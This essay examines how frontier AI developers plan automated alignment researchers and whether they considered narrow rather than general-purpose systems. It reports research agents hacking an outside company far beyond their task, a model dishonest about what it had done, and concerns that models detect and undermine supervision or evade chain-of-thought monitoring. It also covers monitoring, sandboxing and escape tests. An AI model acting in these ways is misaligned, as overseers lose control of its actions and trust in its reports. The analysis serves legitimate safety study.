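# Frontier developers' plans for automated alignment researchers and their reliance on general-purpose models

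## Automated alignment researchers and the ways an AI system can be narrow

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that does this work with little or no human help on each step. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable AI models, have planned since 2022 to hand part of their alignment research to such systems. The companies now use the term in titles of their publications, such as Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

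These companies sell general-purpose models. GPT, Claude and Gemini each learned from broad data, and people use them for many unrelated things. A company that wants an automated alignment researcher can use its existing model or build a more limited system. Whether the companies seriously considered a more limited system depends on what counts as limited. When OpenAI said in 2022 that "narrower" AI systems would be enough for alignment research, "narrower" could have meant that such a system would know less than a general model or only that it would do less.

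### What alignment researchers do all day

Much of the work is fast-paced experimental machine learning. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, a practitioner's guide, describes a daily loop of running an experiment overnight, looking at the results in the morning, deciding what to try next and writing the code. Researchers start with the methods that take the least effort. A researcher with an idea sends 10 to 100 messages to a chatbot, then adds worked examples to the prompt, then samples many answers and keeps the best one, and only after that trains a model. The guide's rough scheme for rating collaborators gives 70% of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly, 20% to setting the direction and 5% to communicating clearly. The job also includes ordinary academic work. One researcher's typical day in *What is it like doing AI safety work* starts with papers and goes on to meetings,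 email, a few hours of coding and some administration.

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides the work into empirical research (designing and running experiments), conceptual research (working out what to aim for and how to measure it), and direct work on making a particular model better behaved. He counts the design of benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers score models on, as conceptual research. In practice, the same people design the benchmark and run the experiment, and the design is often the hardest part.

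Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, draw a related line between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks have clear criteria for success, and experts agree on the right answer: proving a theorem, say, or writing the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, have no such criteria, and on some of them human judgement goes wrong in systematic ways. Alignment has more than its share of these, they argue, because nobody can safely put a powerful model where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers measure stand-ins, such as honesty tests, and then have to judge how much the stand-ins are worth. One candidate remedy is scalable oversight, meaning methods that use AI help to let people judge work they could not judge alone. (Anthropic uses the phrase more loosely, for the whole problem of aligning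 models smarter than people.)

This matters for narrow systems because a crisp task gives a developer something definite to train a specialist on. A fuzzy one does not.

### What it means to automate the work

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) separates three functions that a company can delegate to AI: doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to pursue and approve. It also uses a six-level scale of automation, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. Anthropic estimates that more than 90% of its AI research and development is at that level or higher, though the estimate covers all kinds of AI research, not only alignment. Automation is least advanced in deciding. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and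 colleagues, 2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets a high standard for AI labour. It must safely perform all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He calls AI that meets this standard an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a phrase he takes from Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI in 2022. People may still supervise such a system. The standard includes conceptual research, so a system that only runs experiments well does not meet it.

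### How developers make a general-purpose model

A developer starts with pretraining, in which a neural network processes an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The model gets its breadth from this stage because the text covers nearly every subject. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or actions, a scoring procedure rewards the better ones, and training makes those more likely.

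Newer "reasoning systems" also use computing power to work through intermediate steps before giving a final answer, which has brought gains in mathematics, coding and science, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The last addition is tools, such as web search and the ability to run code. An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal and chooses those steps itself.

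### Four senses of "narrow"

A developer can limit a system at any of these points, and people use the word "narrow" for all of the following:

- *Narrow by training*: the system never learned skills or knowledge outside its field. A chess engine that learned only from chess games is an example.
- *Narrow by fine-tuning*: a general-purpose model gets further training for one job, and keeps much of its general ability.
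- *Narrow by task*: a model of any kind gets only short, well-defined jobs.
- *Narrow by access*: a model of any kind goes without the tools, networks or data that it does not need.

Only narrowness by training guarantees that the system lacks the knowledge in question, but it is also the most expensive kind to arrange. Carlsmith discusses the worry that alignment research requires AI systems to think about dangerous topics such as human psychology, game theory and computer security. A developer could try to build systems that had never been exposed to these topics, but this would depart substantially from standard pretraining on internet text. His strong default assumption is that the leading models will have been exposed to them anyway, and he thinks the added risk of using those models for alignment research is worth taking.

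The four senses are independent, and one project shows most of this. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that takes a single example of a model's bad behaviour, generates many similar cases and fine-tunes the model to behave better. They tried it on flattery in Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct, a small open model, and the rate of flattery on an outside test fell from 68.0% to 42.0%. The model's score on MMLU-Pro, an exam across many academic subjects, barely changed, going from 52.9% to 52.4%. So a model can stay broad after very specific fine-tuning. The team also used a broad model for a narrow task, giving Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model, a prompt that described a good response and having it grade the answers.

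Narrow fine-tuning can accidentally damage a model's general ability, but it is not a reliable way to remove a particular dangerous skill. When the team applied a fixed recipe that suited Qwen to a Llama model of similar size, the Llama model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 46% to 12%. Their agent avoided this drop by spending 85% of its training budget on ordinary data, but it then reduced the flattery only slightly.

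### An example: training a model to flatter less

A flattering model that correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital will apologise and agree if the user replies that it is surely Sydney. Researchers call this sycophancy, and reinforcement learning can encourage it if the reward depends on how pleased users are. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) recommends reducing the reward for pleasing the user where that conflicts with appropriate correction. The research task is to find a training change that does this without teaching the model to contradict users who are right.

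In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this task and nine similar ones to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Four agents surveyed the literature. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small target model. Each proposed a method, submitted its code to an automated check, trained the target for about 30 minutes on one processor, and sent the result to a separate evaluator.

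The entries below indicate whether a narrower system could have managed each step. They are inferences from what the step requires, not test results. The first column assumes a system that learned only from machine-learning papers and code, and the last assumes a general model without internet access or test data.

| Step | Narrow by training | Narrow by fine-tuning | Narrow by task | Narrow by access |
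|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the literature | Can extract training methods; cannot follow papers that lean on psychology | Can do all of it, if the extra training did no damage | Can summarise one paper; cannot choose which papers matter | Can read a library it is given; cannot find what is missing from it |
| Proposing a method | Can recombine published methods; cannot invent a believable, insistent user | Can do both; may stay close to the examples in its extra training | Can rank a list of candidates; cannot ask whether the list fits the problem | Can propose from what it knows; cannot check for very recent work |
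| Writing code | Can do nearly all of it; may misread an instruction about users | Can do all of it; gains most from extra training here | Can write a specified function; cannot settle what the specification leaves open | Can write code; cannot debug it without a place to run it |
| Running the training | Can launch runs and tune settings; cannot see what the change does to users | Can do the same, and inspect the answers too | Can pick a learning rate; cannot abandon a hopeless approach | Can train with a processor and the target's weights; cannot run the hidden test |
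| Interpreting results | Can compute scores; cannot tell tact from flattery | Can read transcripts; may repeat the errors of the people who trained it | Can grade one answer; cannot judge what all the results mean together | Can analyse what it sees; cannot check the fix on withheld data |
| Writing up | Can describe the method; cannot explain why it matters to users | Can do all of it; may copy the habits of its examples, good or bad | Can fill in a section; cannot decide what to claim | Can write from its logs; cannot look up a reference |

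Chen and colleagues provide a little evidence on whether reading helps. They removed parts of their set-up one at a time. The agents closed 29.4% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one with the literature survey and 20.7% without it. Cutting off the internet had no detectable effect. But each condition was a single run, and the complete set-up closed only 23.3% of the gap in another of these comparisons, so the difference of about nine points may be largely noise. The internet result also doesn't suggest that a system with little knowledge would do as well, because Claude Opus 4.8 had already learned from a vast amount of text.

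The proposals were fairly conventional. On sycophancy, 98% of them trained the target on its own non-flattering answers, following an approach from 2023. A system that knew only the machine-learning literature might have proposed the same thing, but it would have more trouble producing the training data. Zhang and colleagues needed conversations in which a user rejects a correct answer and tries to mislead the model, and others in which the user rightly points out a mistake. Writing these requires some understanding of how people argue and of their subject, which could be anything. The narrow system might not need this broad knowledge itself, because it could write a program that gets the material from the target model, which is general. Across all ten tasks in Chen's study, 74% of the methods used the target's own output.

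It is less clear how much agents still need people to propose ideas. Chen and colleagues found that agents did no better when they started from an experienced researcher's idea. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of agents that create benchmarks, found that people are still pivotal in coming up with ideas. The two results are consistent if agents can easily come up with ideas for an existing benchmark but have difficulty coming up with ideas for a new one.

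A specialist AI seems best suited to writing code, since it is easy to check whether a program runs. But coding also involves small judgements. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden aim) and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake. Ordinary software can handle most of the training run, except for choosing the settings, and the Llama model is an example of what a bad choice can do.

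Interpretation is the hardest step to hand to a narrow system, even though the scoring is simple arithmetic. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues computed

closed gap = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is perfect. They then took the geometric mean over the benchmarks, so a method that closes half the gap on two of them and none on a third gets zero overall. Any program can do this. But in a variant where the agents could pursue only proposals that an AI judge rated as novel, the winning sycophancy method did at least as well as usual on the benchmarks and worse in Petri, an audit that tests the model in open-ended conversations. Someone has to decide which result to believe, and a system that only grades single answers never meets the question. Limits on access help at this step, because agents that never see the test examples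 cannot tailor a method to them. The price is that somebody else must run the hidden test and make sense of it.

A developer can greatly change the write-up step to suit a narrow task. Chen's agents wrote a short paper without results before each training run, and a second AI check compared the paper with the code. Most of the writing amounted to filling in a form with the motivation, at least five references, the data and the settings. The form did not cover which claims the results would support.

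Any step that people still do limits the speedup from automating the others. If a system does a share *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job speeds up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *p*), a relation called Amdahl's law. Automating half the work doubles the pace, and automating 90% makes it ten times faster. Pistillo and colleagues think this law explains why companies are under pressure to automate whatever people still do. The law is a good reason to automate all six steps, but it doesn't by itself justify using one general model, since several specialised systems could cover the steps together.

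Narrowness by training would also have limited benefits. Cotton-Barratt points out that the skills for empirical alignment research overlap very heavily with the skills for making AI more capable. A system that knew only machine learning might be useless for manipulating people but still be very good at building its own successor.

### Three tests for "seriously considered"

A company can consider a narrow system in a passing phrase or with a research budget. Three tests keep these apart.

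1. *Mention*: the developer mentions a narrow design in its plan.
2. *Argument*: the developer argues for or against one.
3. *Action*: the developer funds one, builds one, or compares one with a general model.

A company that rejects narrow systems and gives its reasons passes the argument test, because the test is whether it considered the option. A specialised tool that helps human researchers passes the action test only if the developer treated it as a candidate for the researcher's own role. A failure applies only to specific, dated documents, because companies discuss much that they never publish. Each result should also state which sense of "narrow" it refers to, because a developer that runs a general model in a sealed environment has acted on narrowness by access but may never have considered narrowness by training.

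## What OpenAI's published plans say, 2022–2026

OpenAI set out its plan to automate alignment research in *Our approach to alignment research*, posted on 24 August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote the post, which is the source of the word "narrower".

### The August 2022 post

OpenAI planned to train models on human feedback, then to train models that help people evaluate other models, and eventually to train models that do alignment research. It added the later steps because it did not expect the earlier ones to be enough.

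Human feedback worked well on the models of the time. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions, using about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain it. People preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to a pretrained model 100 times larger. But feedback only helps while people can tell good work from bad, and nobody reliably finds every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper. OpenAI was therefore also training models to assist the evaluators, for instance by writing critical comments on a summary.

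OpenAI knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought finding one would probably be very difficult. It set the more modest goal of building and aligning a system that makes faster and better progress on alignment research than people do. The system would then look for better methods, while human researchers spent more and more of their time reviewing its work. This plan depends on an assumption OpenAI stated openly, that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it. The assumption seems safer for tasks with clear, checkable results than for tasks that are judged less precisely.

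At this point OpenAI wrote that matching humans at alignment research required only "narrower" AI systems with human-level abilities in the relevant domains. It expected these systems to be easier to align than general-purpose systems or systems much smarter than humans.

That passage combines two separate limits, one on a system's breadth and one on its level of capability. A chess engine is very narrow but far above human level, while an assistant that could do any office job about as well as the average employee would be broad but no better than human. OpenAI did not say how much each limit contributed to the expected ease, and the reasons it gave elsewhere in the post are all about level. It wrote that aligning its commercial models was much easier than aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be, because people could easily supervise most of the tasks and the models weren't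 smarter than people. A system that knew only machine learning could still produce work that nobody was able to check. So the post gives some reason to prefer a human-level system, but hardly any to prefer a specialised one.

### Which senses of "narrow" the post covers

In the post, OpenAI chose language models for this work because they come "preloaded" with a lot of knowledge, including knowledge of human values, from reading the internet. It added that out of the box they aren't independent agents and don't pursue goals of their own. They also don't need unrestricted internet access to do alignment research, and many of the tasks can be phrased as language or coding problems. OpenAI thought that future versions of InstructGPT, WebGPT (which answered questions by browsing the web and quoting what it found) and Codex (which wrote code) could provide the foundation, but that none of them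 was capable enough yet.

This choice rules out making the model narrow through its training. OpenAI presented a language model's broad knowledge as an advantage for the job. Once knowledge of human values counts as relevant, it is hard to say which parts of the internet a developer could leave out of the training data.

Narrowness by fine-tuning fits better, because WebGPT and Codex were both general language models with extra training for a particular kind of work. InstructGPT is a weaker example, because its extra training prepared it for whatever customers asked. Narrowness by access also fits to some extent, but WebGPT's job was to browse the web, so much depends on what "unrestricted" means. Narrowness by task applies only to the beginning of the plan, when an assistant gets separate language and coding problems. OpenAI ultimately wanted its systems to conceive, implement and study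 new alignment techniques, and to take over almost all of the thinking that the research requires.

In 2022, a "narrower" system meant something like a language model of roughly human ability, fine-tuned for research and without unrestricted internet access. OpenAI would have got most of that from its ordinary products.

### The post's own caveat

One of the limitations OpenAI listed for its approach bears directly on the "narrower" passage. Aligning a model that can meaningfully speed up alignment research might be no easier than aligning AGI. The least capable model useful for that research might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned, in which case OpenAI would get little help from its own systems.

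A model becomes useful for alignment research at some level of capability, *U*, and a badly aligned model becomes dangerous at some level, *D*. If *U* is lower than *D*, a developer can use models that are helpful but not yet dangerous, and can rely on imperfect alignment methods for a while. Otherwise, every model capable enough to be useful is also capable enough to be dangerous if badly aligned. A narrow system would help if it raised *D* without changing *U*, by leaving out harmful abilities that the research doesn't need.

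OpenAI did not state this argument, but it is probably the best one for a narrower system. Whether it works depends on how much the harmful and useful abilities overlap. The overlap may be small for manipulation and biological weapons. It is larger for hacking, since a good research engineer has many of the same skills. On Cotton-Barratt's account, it is close to complete for building more capable AI. The post does not estimate any of these overlaps.

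### Superalignment, 2023–2024

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gives the team's goal as building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up the effort and iteratively align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. This plan resolves an apparent conflict in the 2022 post, which described the system as human-level but also faster and better than humans, because many human-level automated researchers working around the clock could outpace a human team without any one of them being smarter than its members.

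The method had three parts. Suppose that the automated researcher has to judge whether a new training method really made a model less flattering:

1. *Develop a scalable training method.* A second model points out conversations that the human reviewer overlooked, and the reviewer's better-informed rating becomes the reward. This is scalable oversight. The team would also study generalisation, meaning how far good conduct on work that people can check carries over to work that they can't.
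2. *Validate the resulting model.* Automated searches look for situations in which the researcher misreports a result, and for signs of trouble in its internal workings.
3. *Stress-test the whole process.* The team deliberately trains a researcher that hides bad results, and finds out whether the checks from the second part catch it.

OpenAI gave the team four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical problems. It also set aside 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date".

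The announcement and its footnotes don't use the word "narrower" or mention the idea of human-level ability only in the relevant domains, though the text does still limit the level of ability to "roughly human-level". The announcement's only connection to the earlier idea is a hyperlink from the words "automated alignment researcher" to the August 2022 post, which appears in a copy that Longterm Wiki stored in March 2026. The link shows where the plan came from, but it doesn't show that OpenAI still wanted a narrower system in 2023.

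The three-part method would suit a specialised system as well as a general one, and OpenAI did not discuss which it would be. One footnote suggests a difficulty with training a narrow system. OpenAI worried that models might come to detect and undermine supervision during their own training. In most fields, a developer could hope to prevent this by building a system that knew nothing about AI training, but an alignment researcher needs that knowledge because it studies how to supervise AI models.

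According to the explainer *What is superalignment?*, OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever, Leike and other safety researchers had left. The explainer also says the team had expected other companies to develop AI that could do research on making AI more capable, and wanted a framework for alignment ready so that it could use such AI when it arrived.

The Superalignment team apparently never received the compute it was promised. TheBlaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, attributes the team's failure to do its job to this shortage. It describes the pledge loosely as 20% of the company's computing resources. OpenAI's wording covered only the compute it had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount that would be just 2% of the company's total if that total later grew tenfold. Under either wording,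 a shortage of compute would have affected the choice between designs. Fine-tuning an existing model had taken OpenAI very little compute in the case of InstructGPT. A system that is narrow by training needs its own pretraining run, which the team could hardly have carried out without the promised compute.

### An AI researcher that can also do alignment

OpenAI's next public target was for AI research in general. On a livestream in autumn 2025, Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, said OpenAI expected systems that could do intern-level AI research by September 2026 and more advanced AI research by March 2028, The Information reported.

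On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the earlier target by its own measurements. It defined the research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern is partly narrow by task, since people still choose and define the work. The automated AI researcher due in 2028 would be less limited. Fortune (2026) described it as able to set its own research questions, though OpenAI wrote that it should work under human supervision.

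OpenAI wants this researcher to make progress on "deep learning and alignment". It explains the connection to automated alignment research in a single sentence: "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher." In 2023 OpenAI had planned to build an alignment researcher, but by 2026 that was one use of an automated AI researcher.

OpenAI still justifies automated research partly on safety grounds, writing that it could help solve alignment and build defences against other AI. It also admitted that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace with capability. A system that speeds up both alignment and capability research does not obviously improve the balance between them, and much depends on how much of its time goes to each. The September post doesn't give that figure. It sorts the agents' work by stage, such as designing, building and analysing, so an agent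 that builds a test for deception falls into the same category as one that builds a faster training program.

OpenAI has also distanced itself somewhat from the most extreme version of the goal, recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their own successors. In another post from September, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI says that fully autonomous RSI isn't happening and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely.

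### Pachocki's reasons

On the day of the September announcement, Pachocki (2026) published *An Alien Mind*, a long essay about where AI was heading. Much of it is a warning. He thought no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. The essay also comes closer than OpenAI's other plans to explaining why the company relies on general models.

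Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research in particular, but does not prioritise this because RSI and automated alignment research are more urgent. Alignment research therefore remains an aim and influences what the company trains its models to do. In a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) takes Pachocki to mean that developers can steer progress and have so far steered it largely towards RSI and automated alignment researchers. However, Pachocki is discussing the skills of OpenAI's main models and does not consider a separate model for alignment.

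Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI's progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been closely intertwined with general AI progress. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was key to training early AI assistants. The other is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This became possible only after OpenAI built models that reason this way.

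These examples show that researchers need general models as objects of study, but not that the researcher has to be a general model. A specialised system could in principle run experiments on GPT models, just as a human team does. The argument would also have to show that the abilities that make a model good at alignment research come from general progress, which may well be true. Pachocki comes close to saying this when he writes that a satisfactory theory of how models generalise seems unlikely to arrive soon without help from more powerful AI. But more powerful AI doesn't have to be broader, and he doesn't discuss the difference.

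His remaining reason is strategic. Since about 2017 OpenAI has concentrated on a few research directions that improve with more computing power, because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. Pachocki gives the same reason for directing its research towards RSI now. He does not say so, but a company with that policy will be reluctant to start a separate line of models for one internal purpose.

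### How the assumptions of 2022 have held up

In 2022, it was reassuring that language models weren't agents out of the box. OpenAI's research systems are now agents, and in July 2026 a group of them hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki noted that the agents had not tried to trick people into helping them but had taken other actions well outside their task.

The knowledge of human values that language models pick up from the internet has also proved less dependable. According to Pachocki, alignment methods that try to build on the well-behaved part of what a model learned in pretraining do not hold up well under heavy further training. A model that has to achieve very hard objectives can learn motivated reasoning, adjusting its good-sounding thoughts to fit the goal. He also reported that OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring, in part because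 newer models are much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning.

All this makes the 2022 caveat look more serious. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. A month later, it declared that it had achieved its research intern goal. The company did not say that Astra was the intern, and its agents had been doing useful research work for some time before that. Still, the distance between *U* and *D* seems to have been short. Neither *Research acceleration* nor Pachocki's essay, both dated 6 September 2026, returns to the idea of narrower systems, though one might expect this short distance to revive interest in it.

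### Limits on access

OpenAI responded to the July attack mainly by restricting what its models can reach. On 20 July it shut down the service that ran its training environments, and later restored it with many more restrictions. From 7 August it allowed work on Astra only in research environments with higher security. Processor use for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. OpenAI took this as a sign that researchers had found other uses for the compute. These figures cover models in training, so they aren't evidence of whether a less capable model could replace Astra as a researcher.

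On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that something is safe enough to go ahead. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and are built around alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. As part of this safety work, AI agents clean up the training data alongside human reviewers, and automated graders penalise models that exploit flaws in their tests.

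Another rule, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, is that developers should be able to trace every place where a misaligned model has produced data or graded answers, so that they can undo the effects. OpenAI had already warned in 2022 that AI help with evaluation could amplify an assistant's subtle biases. The press reports do not mention a special kind of model for any of these jobs. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz doubted that the guidelines would be enough, but thought that full implementation would put the industry far ahead of where it was.

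According to the same article, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's planned successor, partly because the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. This problem matters a great deal for automated research, because people reviewing an AI's research need to be able to trust its account of the experiments.

By 18 November OpenAI had gone further on access, writing in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the responsible approach was to train frontier models with no live internet access. In 2022 it had said only that alignment research could do without unrestricted access. The rule applies to all frontier models in training, so it was not designed with an alignment researcher in mind. OpenAI also wrote that the July attack showed why it should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in a sealed environment) alone.

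OpenAI tests the sealed environments by having teams of its strongest models try to break out of them. A deliberately limited system would be a poor choice for this safety job, because a weak model's failure to escape shows little about whether a strong one would. This is a good argument for using the most capable model available for work of this kind, but it doesn't apply to reading the literature or grading answers.

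### Later statements, October to December 2026

In the autumn OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a follow-up to its September report. It is mostly about how the company's staff use coding agents, and OpenAI added that readers should not take it as a sign of any intention to pursue full RSI. It reports that human working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, through new hires and transfers. This was the largest absolute increase of any major research area.

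OpenAI's *Safety* page lists nine posts between 7 October and 9 November. None of the titles announces a system for alignment research, though one, from 5 November, introduces GPT-6 Cyber, a model for a single field that OpenAI describes as advancing "aligned cybersecurity agents". Titles are thin evidence, but this one suggests that OpenAI is willing to make a specialised version of its main model when it sees a use for one.

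The most recent proposal comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president. They suggested shared limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December. They argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows.

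OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and on other tests. Perplexity makes sense for general models, which all learn by predicting text, but it would work badly for a specialist. A system trained only on machine-learning papers and code would predict ordinary prose poorly and so look weak, however good it was at AI research. Pachocki has acknowledged a related gap, which is that perplexity does not capture the gains models get from reasoning step by step.

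### The three tests

The table applies the tests to the main texts. "Mention" and "argument" refer to a narrow design for an automated alignment researcher. The entries for the 29 September guidelines are based on press reports.

| Text | Mention | Argument | Action | Sense of "narrow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 24 August 2022 | Yes | Barely: an expectation and a caveat | No: points to future versions of existing models | Fine-tuning, access and, at first, task |
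| OpenAI, 5 July 2023 | Only through a link | No | No: funds a team, specifies no narrow design | None |
| OpenAI, 6 September 2026 | No | No | Partly: people define the intern's tasks | Task |
| Pachocki, 6 September 2026 | No | Indirectly, in favour of general progress | No | None |
| Safety-case guidelines, 29 September 2026 | None reported | None reported | Containment for all frontier models in training | Access |
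| OpenAI, 18 November 2026 | No | Only about internet access in training | No live internet for any frontier model in training | Access |

The 2022 result on argument is borderline. OpenAI stated that narrower systems should be easier to align and gave a reason to doubt that this would help, which is more than a passing mention. But it did not explain why narrower systems would be easier to align or compare one with a general system, so a stricter reader would fail it.

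The entries under "action" also need careful reading. The research intern gets well-defined tasks because it still needs human direction, which OpenAI intends to change by 2028. The restrictions on access are deliberate and expensive, but they are a way of containing general models. OpenAI's posts of August 2022, July 2023 and 6 September 2026 neither propose nor reject training a model to be narrow.

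## What Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's published plans say

OpenAI announced its automated alignment researcher in official posts. Anthropic has discussed the subject in company statements and in essays by its staff, and the essays are much more specific. Google DeepMind's safety team explains its plans mostly by describing its research. The clearest discussion of a more limited system comes from an Anthropic researcher, who wrote that his essay did not commit the company to anything.

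### Anthropic's case for frontier models

Anthropic published its company statement *Core views on AI safety* on 8 March 2023, about half a year after OpenAI's first plan. Anthropic argued that safety researchers need frontier models, the most capable models of the time, because large models differ in kind from small ones and some of the differences appear suddenly. It added that the most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. These methods include debate, in which AI systems argue against each other, and Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from written principles. Anthropic also expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models could show it.

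Anthropic considered doing the research on smaller, less capable models. It rejected this for the reasons above, while admitting that safety work at the frontier could speed up the release of dangerous technology. Using smaller models would reduce capability, but not necessarily the range of fields the models cover. Anthropic did not discuss a model that is strong in one field and ignorant of others.

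These reasons, like Pachocki's at OpenAI, also concern the models that researchers study. Anthropic wrote that it uses the same models to help with alignment research, and that its capabilities work improves them. Its reason for using them this way is that people may not be able to give enough accurate feedback to train an advanced model, and the model may fool them. Anthropic concluded that AI systems would have to partly supervise themselves or help people supervise them. It found this promising because language models learn a lot about human values in pretraining, and it expected larger models to have a more accurate picture of those values.

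OpenAI had made nearly the same point when it called language models "preloaded". The point is a stronger objection to training models narrowly when their task is judging behaviour than when it is writing code or running experiments.

Anthropic expected AI systems to assist with alignment research, and thought that training models to be honest and open to correction would make this possible. It did not set a goal of building an automated alignment researcher. It also left open whether future AI in general would act independently or only produce information for people. A system that only produced information would be far more limited than today's agents, and Anthropic did not propose it as a design.

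Process-oriented learning, an idea in the statement, does limit a system, though not in any of the four senses of "narrow". Experts reward a model for the individual steps it takes, regardless of whether it reaches the goal. An automated researcher trained this way would be rewarded for a sound experiment, whatever the result. Anthropic thought that training models only in this way might be the simplest solution to many safety problems, because a model would gain nothing from steps it could not justify to people. The method restricts what training rewards, so the model can still know as much as any other.

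### The in-house research assistant

In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, set out what the company would have to get right. Anthropic allowed him to share it, but he stressed that it contained no firm commitments and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points.

Bowman divides the coming years into periods by the ability of Anthropic's best models. The first period is preparation. In the second, which he calls "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", the best models are roughly human-level and are becoming transformative AI, which could replace a person in any remote job. Anthropic relies on these models, which are general-purpose by definition, for much of the research on aligning their superhuman successors. By the end of this period, the company must have solved the core problems of alignment, or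 something almost as hard, such as making AI systems reliably accept correction.

Bowman then briefly considers whether Anthropic might get by with aligning only an AI research assistant that it used in-house under heavy monitoring by experts. He sets this aside because it would leave the company in "a very delicate situation". He expects Anthropic to want to release its systems widely and fairly soon, both to benefit other people and to stay viable as a business. He therefore argues that it should not settle for alignment methods that depend on elaborate constraints or expert monitoring, since nobody could release a product under those conditions.

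The assistant in this passage is narrow in access and, to some extent, in task, but Bowman does not suggest that it would know less than Claude. His reasons for passing over it all concern effects outside the research group. He doesn't claim that it would do worse research or be harder to align, and he concedes that the approach might be enough.

It is also unclear why Anthropic would have to choose. It could align the in-house assistant first and then have it look for methods that suit a public product. Competitors could sell comparable systems in the meantime, while Anthropic kept its own in-house. Whether that is tolerable depends on how long the delay lasts, and Bowman gives no estimate.

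He still expects some limits on access, because Anthropic would probably not trust its models with full access to its code and infrastructure. Engineers' time would therefore continue to limit the work. He also lists "nerfing", or removing particular capabilities from a model, among the research that could support a safety case. This is similar to training a model to be narrow, but he wants it as evidence that a model is safe to deploy. He describes staying near the frontier as perhaps the top priority of the first period, subject to safety constraints. A company that follows this advice will have a strong general model available, whether or not it would have chosen one for alignment research.

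### The argument in "Bumpers"

Bowman's *Putting up Bumpers* (April 2025) gives a fuller argument for relying on early general systems. The essay appeared on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog and again presents his own opinions, though he reports that the approach had already motivated major parts of the company's safety research. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter.

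He has in mind "early AGI" that matches a human expert in at least some key domains and would take on the first autonomous alignment projects that people depend on. Such a system could have fairly uneven abilities, but he describes building it the way general-purpose models are usually built. The developer starts from a pretrained model, fine-tunes it into a helpful and honest agent, and deploys it both for internal research and to customers.

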